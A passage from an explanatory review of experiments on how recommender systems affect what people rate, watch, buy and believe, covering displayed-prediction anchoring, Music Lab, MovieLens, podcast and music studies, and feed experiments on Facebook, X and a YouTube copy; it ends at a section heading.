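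| When viewers saw the prediction | Average rating if it was 1.5 | Average rating if it was 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a "tentative" system | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

Viewers who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average.

In the next experiment, 197 people rated programmes they knew, and a real recommender then picked each person a programme they hadn't seen. It displayed its actual prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the actual prediction in the raised group and 0.12 stars below it in the lowered group. Showing the actual prediction had no detectable effect compared with showing none.

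The last experiment used jokes, so that each person could respond to many alterations. Sixty-one people rated 50 jokes to train the system, then rated 40 more with predictions on display. The researchers had moved 30 of these predictions up or down by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. Ratings shifted in proportion, by about 0.35 stars for every star of alteration. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people tended, if anything, to move away from the displayed number.

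*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a review of this research by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, gives the general size of the effect as 0.35 stars for each star added to the displayed rating, but that is the figure for jokes. The television experiments imply a smaller effect. For the sitcom, a three-star difference in the displayed rating produced a gap of 0.70 stars, or 0.23 per star, and the experiment with the real recommender gives 0.17 per star.

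### Did enjoyment change, or only the rating?

However, the displayed rating may have changed what viewers reported without changing how much they enjoyed the show. A viewer who would otherwise have given the sitcom three stars might give it three and a half because the displayed rating seemed authoritative, even if they laughed no more than they would have without it.

The timing of the prediction provides the best evidence on whether it changes enjoyment or only ratings. A prediction shown after the episode can't make the episode any funnier, yet it produced a gap of 0.55 stars. The researchers conclude that anchoring probably operates while people are deciding on a rating. If a prediction also affected the viewing, the gap should be larger among people who saw it beforehand. It was 0.15 stars larger, but the published means and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.33 for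 that difference. The experiment therefore shows that a number can change ratings without changing the experience, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect on enjoyment as well.

The finding about trust has the same weakness. The "tentative" prediction had no significant effect, and the journal version concludes from this that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems. But the gaps of 0.70 and 0.25 differ by 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.35, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

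Later experiments by the same group further support the idea that predictions change the ratings people report rather than how much they enjoy things. The group tried seven ways of displaying a prediction, and none removed the bias. Graphical displays weakened it, and it was stronger when the prediction used the same format as the rating scale. A matching format makes the number easier to copy, but there is no obvious reason a joke would be funnier after a numeral than after a row of stars. The group also tested lists labeled as the system's top picks. These produced the usual bias when predicted ratings appeared beside the items, but no discernible bias when they didn't. If being told that the system had chosen something for them made people enjoy it more, the lists without ratings should have had some effect too.

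Asking people to name a price is a different test, because exaggerating costs them money. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments in which college students (169 in total, according to The Lowdown Blog, 2018) named their own price for digital songs, up to 99 cents. The students saw either random star ratings presented as personal predictions, or real predictions that the researchers had altered. Higher ratings raised the prices they offered, even when they had to listen to a sample first.

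The size of the effect is less certain. The 2022 review puts it at almost 20% per star, while *Shawn Curley*, a Carlson School article on the research, gives 10 to 15%. On a 50-cent song, that is between 5 and 10 cents per star.

These results show that people weren't simply copying a number from one star scale to another, and that the bias persists when money is at stake. But people are also making a judgement when they name a price, and they do so with the rating fresh in their minds. A student unsure what a song is worth might reasonably treat a high rating as evidence that it is worth more, without enjoying the sample more.

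None of the three rating experiments tested whether people's tastes changed. To do that, researchers would have to hide the displayed rating and ask people for their own ratings again later, or see whether people who had seen an inflated rating chose to watch another episode. According to the 2022 review, little research has looked at whether the bias lasts even a day. On this point the evidence is weaker than that from James Cutting's test with Impressionist paintings, in which students made their choices weeks after seeing the slides.

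### How a wrong prediction can look accurate

Even if a displayed prediction changes only the rating people report and not their taste, it makes the platform's data less reliable. Platforms used people's ratings both to check old predictions and to train the software that made new ones. If a prediction pulls the rating towards itself, the software is checked and trained on ratings that partly reflect its own earlier predictions.

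Suppose a viewer would give film A 3 stars and film B 4 stars if she saw no predictions. The system gets both wrong, predicting 4.5 for A and 2.5 for B. Using the figure from the joke experiment, her rating moves 35% of the way from her own view to the prediction:

reported rating = own rating + 0.35 × (prediction − own rating)

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with no prediction shown | 3.00 | 4.00 |
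| System's prediction | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| Rating she reports | 3.53 | 3.48 |
| Actual error | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Error the platform measures | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The platform underestimates its error by about a third. It also records that she liked A slightly better than B, when she preferred B by a full star. Collaborative filtering would then wrongly match her with people who prefer A.

Retraining can undo some of the damage. If the system replaced its predictions with these reported ratings, it would next display about 3.5 for each film. Similar viewers would then report about 3.2 for A and 3.8 for B, closer to the truth. In practice the old ratings usually stay in the training data, which slows the correction. The MovieLens researchers similarly concluded that a system flooded with fake ratings would take longer to recover than designers had assumed, because the fake ratings also influence the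 honest ones. They recommended letting users rate films without considering the prediction.

### From predicted stars to popularity counts

The experiments on predicted stars tested a kind of interface that is now mostly gone. Netflix moved to a "percent match" and a thumbs up or down, and feeds such as X's rank posts by predictions that users never see. More recent research treats anchoring as one bias among many. *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (2024), for example, cites the 2011 experiments alongside work on conformity and on the order of items in a list. Newer trials, such as the one by Luo and colleagues on short videos, measure people's behavior instead of their ratings. Chatbots can argue for a film as well as score it, and researchers have tested that kind of persuasion separately.

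Popularity counts, such as views, likes and followers, are still widespread, and they can affect ratings in much the same way as personal predictions. In the joke experiments that the 2022 review describes, an average of other users' ratings biased people about as much as a personal prediction did, and showing both together had no greater effect than showing one. Counts can also affect what people try, and the best-known experiments on this are the Music Lab studies.

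For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Across two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, chose songs to play, rated them and could download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", all starting from zero downloads, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

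Random assignment meant that tastes were about the same in every world. If each song had simply succeeded on its merits, the same songs should have done well everywhere. To measure how far this failed, Salganik and colleagues took each song's share of downloads and averaged the differences between pairs of worlds:

unpredictability of song i = average of |share in world j − share in world k| over all pairs of worlds

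A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 8% in another contributes a difference of 6 percentage points. To measure how much difference chance alone would make, the researchers repeatedly split the people who saw no counts into two random groups. Visible counts made success less predictable than chance alone did. They also made it more unequal, with popular songs taking a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than they did without counts. Songs that did best without counts rarely did badly with them, and those that did worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

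The effect was larger in the experiment that listed songs in order of downloads than in the one that scattered them over a grid. Salganik and colleagues call this a stronger social signal. But sorting also puts popular songs where people look first, so some of the increase may come from position alone. Recommenders also control the position of items, even when they don't display counts.

Music Lab is strong evidence that recommendations change what people choose, but it provides little evidence about whether they change people's tastes. A visitor choosing among 48 unknown songs can use the counts to decide which to try, with no change in what they enjoy. Each person took part only once, so the experiments couldn't track anyone's taste over time.

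### When the ranking is false

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking for some of their 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold across the whole market.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed these data and five other sets of experiments. He argues that false popularity usually fades. For a worse option A to keep its lead over a better option B, each new person must choose A at least as often as earlier people did:

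probability that the next person chooses A ≥ share of earlier people who chose A

In his example, only 15% of people would choose A if they saw no counts, but by chance 95% of the early choosers picked it. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, they choose A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once as many people have chosen at this rate as chose early, A's overall share is down to 75%, and the next people choose it only 45% of the time. If this continues, A's share ends up back near 15%.

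In the Music Lab data, van de Rijt found that the better songs were still recovering popularity when the experiments stopped. He then ran an experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option won in every trial. He defines "better" as what at least half of people would choose without the crowd's influence, so these results suggest that false popularity can hide a group's tastes for a while without replacing them.

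The argument assumes that people can still consider the unpopular option. Van de Rijt notes that limited shelf space or uneven media attention would break this assumption, and so would a recommender that stops offering B once A is ahead. The 85% who would prefer B then can't choose it, and A can keep its lead indefinitely even if no one comes to like it more.

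## Field experiments on what people watch, listen to and buy

Experiments on real services give the best evidence for the consumption claim, that recommendations change what people watch, hear and buy. Users of these services can ignore a recommendation, look it up first or leave it for later, while people in laboratory studies are asked to judge a song or an episode on the spot. Field experiments provide less evidence about taste, because most of them record only choices.

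### Seeing a film and having it recommended

A recommendation might lead someone to watch a film just by bringing it to their attention, or by giving them reason to think they would enjoy it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these effects on MovieLens, the site where Cosley and colleagues had earlier tested skewed star ratings. MovieLens neither streams nor sells films, so it gains nothing by steering people towards one film over another. Users go there to find something to watch, see it elsewhere, and come back to rate it.

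The researchers followed 1,006 active users for about six months in 2021. For each user, they took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and went down the list three at a time, randomly assigning one film to a recommended group, one to an exposure-only group and one to a control group. Each user therefore had three groups of 250 films that should have suited them about equally well.

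When users visited the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films from the recommended and exposure-only groups. For each film they hadn't watched, users predicted how they would rate it and said how sure they were. They then reached the home page, where the top row showed eight "top picks", all from the recommended group.

| Group | Where users met the films | Share of films watched |
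|---|---|---|
| Control | Neither the survey nor the top picks | 1.2% |
| Exposure-only | The survey | 1.4% |
| Recommended | The survey and the top picks | 3.2% |

These figures cover the films that users encountered in the experiment and the films matched with them. Exposure added 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation added another 1.8. The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as a rise over the control group, but its regression adds them to the effect of exposure, which gives 3.2%.

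The split between exposure and recommendation depends on what counts as watching a film. The table uses the stricter of two measures, which counts a film only if the user saw it during the experiment, and there exposure accounts for a tenth of the total effect. If any new rating counts, exposure adds 1.1 points and recommendation another 1.3, so exposure accounts for nearly half. The stricter measure is more believable, because seeing an old favourite in a survey may prompt someone to rate it years after watching it.

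In the current version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), the researchers still conclude that information matters more than exposure, and add that this is particularly true for less experienced consumers.

### Information or a change in taste

The survey answers help explain why people watched the recommended films. Users were about one percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it. They were about three percentage points less likely to watch a film they were completely unsure about than one they were certain about.

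On average, recommending a film had no detectable effect on the rating users expected to give it or on how sure they were. But when users had been unsure to begin with, a recommendation made them somewhat more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. Recommendations also raised the chance that users would visit the page with the film's trailer, synopsis and cast, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%.

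The recommendations seem to have informed people rather than changed their tastes. People gave these answers before watching the film, so watching it couldn't yet have changed what they liked. A new fondness for a kind of film should also change what people expect of films they already know a lot about, but the recommendations changed expectations only for films people knew little about.

The home page also displayed a predicted star rating beside each film. In the experiments on displayed ratings, seeing such a number shifted people's own ratings towards it. In this study, the predicted ratings didn't, on average, change what users expected of an unwatched film by the next survey. This is weak evidence that the effect of a displayed rating fades once people no longer see it, though users may not have noticed the rating at all.

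The changes in belief are too small to account for the extra viewing, however. For the films that users were least sure about, a recommendation brought the expected rating about 0.055 stars closer to the prediction and reduced uncertainty by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every expected rating moved upwards, the rates above imply

0.055 × 1 point + 0.017 × 3 points ≈ 0.1 points

of extra viewing, compared with the 1.8 points that recommendation added. Aridor and colleagues point out one reason for a shortfall. The surveys cover only unwatched films, so anyone whom a recommendation persuaded to watch a film dropped out of the belief data for that film.

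Convenience may explain some of the rest. Films in the top row could reappear on later visits and linked directly to their trailers, while films in the survey had a poster but no link. The 1.8 points therefore include the effects of extra exposure and less effort as well as the effect of information.

The experiment also couldn't have detected a general change in taste, because the researchers randomised films rather than people. Suppose a user grew fond of westerns because her top picks included many of them. Her control group would contain about as many westerns as her recommended group, so she would watch more films from both. The difference in viewing between the groups, which is what the experiment measures, would stay about the same.

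Learning could produce the same pattern. Users were more certain about films that resembled ones they had already watched. In the site's data on film attributes, for example, the films most similar to *John Wick* include two of its sequels and *The Equalizer*. So someone who enjoys one recommended thriller knows better what to expect from similar ones and may watch more of them. She would appear to have acquired a new taste, but she might only have discovered one she already had, like the consumer in the model by Della Lena and colleagues. Recommendations alone did not make users more certain about similar films, so any such learning seems to come from watching.

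These users were also unusually keen on films, and each had rated more than 100. If information matters most to inexperienced viewers, the effect could be larger among ordinary viewers. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited were included in the analysis. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), which describes the data collected by this method, warns of selection bias in who responds and of limited coverage of the films.

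### Sales and variety

Recommendations and popularity signals also affect what people pay for. *Culling the Herd* describes an experiment on a video-on-demand service that added a menu of its most popular films. For 24 weeks from July 2012, the company randomly changed the order of the films and the number of "likes" beside each one. In that time, 22,043 users rented films from the menu, at prices from $1.30 to $5.20. People rented a film more often when the menu showed more likes beside it. Because the company changed the numbers at random, the difference can't be due to better films attracting more likes.

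It is hard to tell from extra sales of one film whether a recommender is changing someone's habits, so other researchers have measured variety. They distinguish the variety in what one person consumes from the variety across all customers, and a recommender can increase one while reducing the other.

In a field experiment on sales diversity, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that recommendations led shoppers to explore new items, but that shoppers tended to explore the same ones, according to the summary in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022). Suppose ten shoppers each buy one product, all different. If recommendations lead each of them to add the same two bestsellers, every shopper buys three products instead of one, but the two bestsellers make up 20 of the shop's 30 sales.

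David Holtz and colleagues found nearly the reverse in a randomised experiment on Spotify, published in 2020. Some users got podcast recommendations tailored to them, while others saw podcasts popular among people like them. Tailored recommendations led people to listen to more podcasts. They also made each person's listening less varied, while increasing the variety across all users.

These results are compatible because the experiments had different baselines. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with none at all, while Holtz and colleagues compared tailored recommendations with a list of popular shows. A list of popular shows pushes everyone towards the same few items, so replacing it with tailored recommendations spreads listening across more shows. Luo and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that the effect on variety depends on the recommender's design.

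Measuring a recommender's effect requires a comparison group. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites earlier evidence that people's consumption narrows over time even without recommendations. If researchers only compared people before and after they started using a recommender, they could mistake narrowing that would have happened anyway for an effect of the software.

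Variety measures what people consume, so even with a good comparison group, it can change with what the app offers while tastes stay the same. Holtz and colleagues also found some changes in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't altered. That suggests people remembered something from the recommendations, but knowing that a podcast exists would be enough to make someone search for it, even if their tastes hadn't changed.

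Liang and Willemsen tested whether a recommender could lead people towards music far from their usual choices. According to Porcaro and colleagues, Liang and Willemsen found that design choices, such as putting distant genres at the top of the list, could encourage exploration in both the short and the long term. People need to try something before they can acquire a taste for it. But they may try whatever is at the top of a list because it is easy to reach, so we can't tell from their choices alone whether they came to enjoy the music.

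### Four weeks of electronic music

Porcaro and colleagues came closer to measuring taste by asking people about their attitudes to a genre before and after a month of recommendations. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who weren't frequent listeners to electronic music. After four weeks without any mixes, participants received a three-minute mix every weekday for another four weeks. Half heard a different kind of electronic music each day, and the others heard only trance. Four weeks after the last mix, everyone filled in a final questionnaire.

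Most experiments on mere exposure repeat the same items. This one tested whether hearing some electronic tracks would make people more open to the genre as a whole.

They asked whether participants would be open to listening to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. The table gives the share who were open to at least an hour a week.

| Group | Before the mixes | Four weeks after the last mix |
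|---|---|---|
| Diverse mixes | 73% | 86% |
| Trance only | 76% | 82% |

The percentages make the change look larger than it was. In the diverse group, 33 of 45 people were open at the start and 36 of 42 at the end. In the trance group, the counts were 37 of 49 and 36 of 44. The trance group therefore ended with one fewer open listener. Its percentage rose because the number of less open people who answered fell from twelve to eight, which dropouts alone could explain. In the diverse group, at least three people must have become more open.

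Porcaro and colleagues also compared each person's scores over time. Openness had risen slightly by the end of the four weeks of mixes. By the final questionnaire the rise was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16), and the two groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.73). The researchers conclude that exposure increases openness but that the effect fades quickly once the recommendations stop.

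The groups differed more in what they did after each mix. Participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the diverse group opened it, compared with 9 in the trance group. The diverse group seemed to like the mixes somewhat less, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.10). Some of them opened the playlist even after mixes that most of the group disliked.

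A recommender trained on clicks would favour the diverse mixes, while one trained on ratings would lean towards trance. People may click on unfamiliar music out of curiosity, so a rise in clicks is poor evidence that they have started to like it.

An indirect measure of liking didn't rise either. In a timed test, participants sorted pleasant words, unpleasant words and the names of electronic genres. People who associate a genre with pleasant things should be faster when its name shares a key with the pleasant words. Scores fell slightly on average, from mildly positive to about neutral. But participants never learned which genres they were hearing, so names such as "vaporwave" may have meant nothing to them.

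Participants did learn about the music. Before hearing the mixes, 79% of the diverse group disagreed that electronic music tends to use acoustic instruments, but afterwards only about half disagreed. The trance group's opinion barely changed, which makes sense because trance rarely uses acoustic instruments. As with the films on MovieLens, the clearest change was in what people believed about the recommended items.

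Every group in the experiment received mixes, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the music from the effect of answering the same questionnaire six times for researchers with an obvious interest in electronic music. The season might also matter, because the study ran from May to July and participants associated the genre with parties.

The experiment was also small, with 94 people in the main analysis. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could easily have missed a modest one. The twenty mixes added up to only an hour of music. Listening records, which worked for only 66 accounts, suggest that participants played about that much music every day. A streaming service could easily supply far more of a genre in a month, and we can't tell from this experiment what effect that would have.

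### When the software changes instead of the listener

All of these experiments are meant to measure how people respond to a recommender. But the recommender also responds to people, and the short-video experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how an experimenter could mistake one response for the other. In that experiment, a week of boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed led to weeks of extra late-night use.

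Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the software, which had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and so had rarely shown them any. The campaign produced data on that interest, and the next update changed the feed even though the boost had ended. The boost added at most one clip to each user's feed, but total use of the app rose by 2.2% during the campaign and stayed about 1% higher for the next six weeks.

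Suppose a researcher has only the viewing records. People in the boosted group watch more games and anime than the control group, and the difference lasts for two months. Because the company assigned people at random, the researcher can conclude that the campaign caused the difference, but can't tell whether it changed people's tastes or the software that picks their videos. The boosted group went on to receive different feeds, so they might have watched different things even if their tastes had stayed the same.

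Luo and colleagues could separate these possibilities better than most because they had records of both what the software offered and what people watched. Categories more closely linked with celebrity content tended to have larger increases in their share of the feed. Conversion rates (the fraction of offered videos that people watched) also rose, but the size of the rise had no clear relation to a category's link with celebrity content (p = 0.23). If the clips had made people keener on celebrities and similar entertainment, conversion rates should have risen more in the categories closest to celebrity content. Live-stream viewing, which the feed's ranking didn't control, stayed the same.

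Some details fit the explanation less well. Celebrity videos rose only from 2.03% to 2.04% of recommendations in the eight weeks after the campaign, while games rose from 3.92% to 4.07%. This is odd if the software mainly learned that people liked celebrities. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest change among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the software's predictions would be least certain for them. The estimates follow that pattern, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

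The campaign could have changed people's feeds partly by getting them to stay up later. The ranking takes the time of day into account, so people who stay up later will see more of what the software offers at night. If that includes a lot of games and anime, their feeds would change even if the software had learned nothing new about them.

A firmer test would have been to serve some people from both groups with an old copy of the recommender after the campaign. Any remaining difference in what the two groups watched would then have come from the people rather than the recommender. The MovieLens experiment had some of this protection, because the researchers kept each film in the same group for the whole six months.

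### Which claims these experiments can test

The experiments differ in which claims they can test: that recommender systems change what people consume, that they change people's tastes, or that systems trained for engagement change tastes because doing so increases engagement.

| Experiment | Consumption | Taste | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues, films | Yes | Only beliefs about particular films; a general change in taste would cancel out | No |
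| *Culling the Herd*, film rentals | Yes | No; it counts rentals | No |
| Lee and Hosanagar, shopping | Yes | No; it counts purchases | No |
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | Yes | No; it counts listening | No |
| Liang and Willemsen, music genres | Yes, for exploration | Not from choices alone | No |
| Porcaro and colleagues, electronic music | Only for the optional playlists | In part; it measures attitudes over time but has no unexposed group | No |
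| Luo and colleagues, short videos | Yes | No; the feed changed along with people's behaviour | No |

There is good evidence that recommendations change what people consume. On MovieLens, they more than doubled the small share of matched films that people watched, and experiments on rentals, shopping and podcasts also found effects on what people chose. The evidence that recommendations change tastes comes from one small experiment, in which openness to a genre rose slightly but most of the increase later faded.

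To test the incentive claim, researchers would have to train recommenders for different goals, assign people to them at random and compare how their tastes develop. None of these experiments did that. The short-video campaign comes closest, because a system built to maximise use learned something that increased use. But a system can also increase use by matching people more accurately with what they already like, and Luo and colleagues think that is what happened.

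## Experiments on social media feeds

The largest randomised tests of whether ranking changes people come from social media. Some enrolled thousands of users for weeks or months. Unlike most of the experiments on films, podcasts and shopping, they surveyed users' opinions as well as recording their behaviour. However, they measured political attitudes, not tastes, and those attitudes can shift just because a person's beliefs have changed.

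One outcome in these studies, affective polarisation, is closer to liking. It is the hostility people feel towards the other political party compared with their own. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The ratings reflect feelings rather than opinions on policy, though they still depend partly on what people believe the other side is like.

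### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, researchers worked with Meta to test how the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram affected users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a sample of consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil language on Facebook. The researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

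Related experiments with Meta gave people feeds with fewer reshared posts, or fewer posts from sources they agreed with. These changes didn't affect political attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess.

There are reasons to be cautious about the conclusion some draw from these results, that the algorithms are not to blame. A chronological feed changes several things at once, so the effect of more untrustworthy content could offset the effect of less incivility. Meta also made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed during the experiment, so the comparison group wasn't using the ordinary algorithm throughout. Everyone in the study had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, which turned out to matter for interpreting the result.

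### Switching it on

In 2023, users of X could choose between a "For you" feed, in which an algorithm ranked posts, some from accounts they didn't follow, and a "Following" feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on these feeds without X's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final sample was 4,965 people.

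Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The study could therefore test both switching the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it and switching it off for people who had.

Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation.

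The averages for individual questions show the pattern more clearly.

| Feed before → feed during the experiment | Priorities that match Republicans' | Call the investigations into Trump unacceptable | Negative view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
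| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The three groups that had used the algorithm before or during the experiment gave similar answers. Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. After seven weeks, the people who switched the algorithm on answered much like those who had used it all along.

The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. The share of conservative posts rose from about 15% to 17%, while liberal posts barely changed, from 32% to 33%. The largest political change was in the mix of sources, with posts from news organisations falling from 27% of the feed to 11% and posts from political activists rising from 22% to 27%. People may have moved to the right because they saw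 more conservative activism, because they saw less news, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the algorithm changed both at once.

### Why switching off is a different test

Suppose an algorithm affects opinion in two ways. One part of the effect, A, lasts only while the algorithm is choosing the posts. The other, B, remains after someone switches it off. Then

effect of switching on = A + B

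effect of switching off = −A

In the second experiment, both the people who kept the algorithm and those who gave it up had used it for months or years. Any lasting effect of that use (B) is present in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. If the effect that ends when the algorithm is switched off (A) is close to zero and B is 0.12, switching the algorithm on moves opinion by 0.12 and switching it off does nothing, which is roughly what happened on X. Likewise, comparing people who have just stopped French lessons with people still taking them reveals little about how much French the lessons taught.

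The Meta experiment measured only the effect of switching off the algorithmic feed. Its null result is evidence that A was small on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, but it is not evidence about B.

The difference between the two results on X is probably not due to chance. If switching on and switching off had equal and opposite effects, the two estimates should add up to about zero. Their sum is 0.14, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.05.

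Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effect lasts mostly because it changes which accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from accounts they didn't follow, and some users began following them. Switching the algorithm on increased people's following of conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations, while switching it off had no detectable effect on whom people followed. The researchers also checked what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they were using. About 24% of the posts would have come from conservative accounts for people who had switched the algorithm on, compared with about 15% for people who hadn't. Someone who then switched the algorithm off would keep seeing posts from the accounts they had started following.

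If this is right, much of the lasting effect is in the user's account settings and may not be in the user's mind. Similarly, in the short-video experiment by Luo and colleagues, a week of boosted clips changed what the software recommended for weeks afterwards. Following a new account could also be the kind of change that Freitas-Groff attributed to information rather than a new taste. Researchers could restore people's old lists of followed accounts to measure how much of the shift in opinion remained without the new ones.

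The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete because no one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer what would happen from two different groups of people, and they say only that continued following helps to explain the asymmetry. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a press release from Roland Hodler's university, the University of St. Gallen, states that it "explains the asymmetry".

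The paper's interpretation is more cautious because the two groups chose their original feeds. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree, and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the groups to match on these characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry. But people who change a default may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control, and may respond differently to the same posts.

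X gives everyone the algorithmic feed unless they opt out, so many people on the chronological feed had presumably used the algorithmic one before. If the algorithm's effects last, these people should already have shown some of them when the experiment began, leaving a smaller effect to detect. They may have left the algorithmic feed before it promoted the material people saw in the experiment, or stopped following the accounts it introduced. The paper doesn't have the histories needed to check.

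The main result depends on only about 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed, in groups of 626 and 580. Attitudes were self-reported, and the researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end, so they couldn't correct for any chance differences between the groups at the start. The outcomes they measured at both the start and the end, partisanship and affective polarisation, didn't change. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

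The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The results also come only from X in the summer of 2023, and the platform has since rebuilt its ranking software.

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the effects seem to come from amplification and higher engagement, not direct ideological persuasion. This reasonably describes the algorithm, which favoured posts that attract attention. But the users' answers did change, so the amplified posts, or the absence of the news they displaced, presumably persuaded some of them.

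Experiments that take people off a platform give some support to the idea that followed accounts matter, because people who leave Facebook lose the posts from accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

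### One-sided recommendations on a copy of YouTube

The X experiment compared two whole feeds. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) aimed to isolate the effect of one-sided recommendations. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

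In the first three experiments, participants started with a liberal or conservative video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Some participants were shown two recommendations on each side of the issue, while for others three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched. A typical session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again right after it.

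The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Averaged across the three experiments, they made liberal participants 6 percentage points more likely to choose liberal videos than balanced recommendations did, and conservative participants 12 points less likely. In one experiment, slanted recommendations added about seven minutes to the sessions of moderates who began with a liberal video.

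Attitudes moved much less. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 toward the conservative end and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05. Liu and colleagues had enough participants to reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so they can rule out large immediate shifts.

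However, the two groups' viewing differed less than the length of the session suggests. Each person chose at most four videos, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is between a quarter and a half of one video. Liu and colleagues defend the short sessions by noting that the median persuasion experiment they reviewed showed people its material for only 101 seconds. But those experiments typically compare people who saw a message with people who didn't, whereas here both groups watched much the same mixture of videos. The researchers did find a small difference in attitudes between moderates who had started with videos from opposite sides and then got slanted recommendations.

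The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment, in which participants could not choose their videos. They watched a fixed sequence about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more extreme. This directly tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommendations lead people towards ever more extreme views, which is close to what Russell feared. Whether the sequence was liberal or conservative had a modest effect on moderates' views, but increasing extremity had no detectable effect on anyone. Nearly 90% of participants said they had learned something new.

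The recommendations the researchers collected from YouTube didn't become more extreme either. Researchers have also examined this question in audits with automated accounts. Liu and colleagues stress that their experiments can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on a small group of unusually susceptible people. YouTube might also have been different before it changed its recommendations in 2019, although the slanted condition was meant to be more slanted than the current system.

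### Changing the tone of the feed

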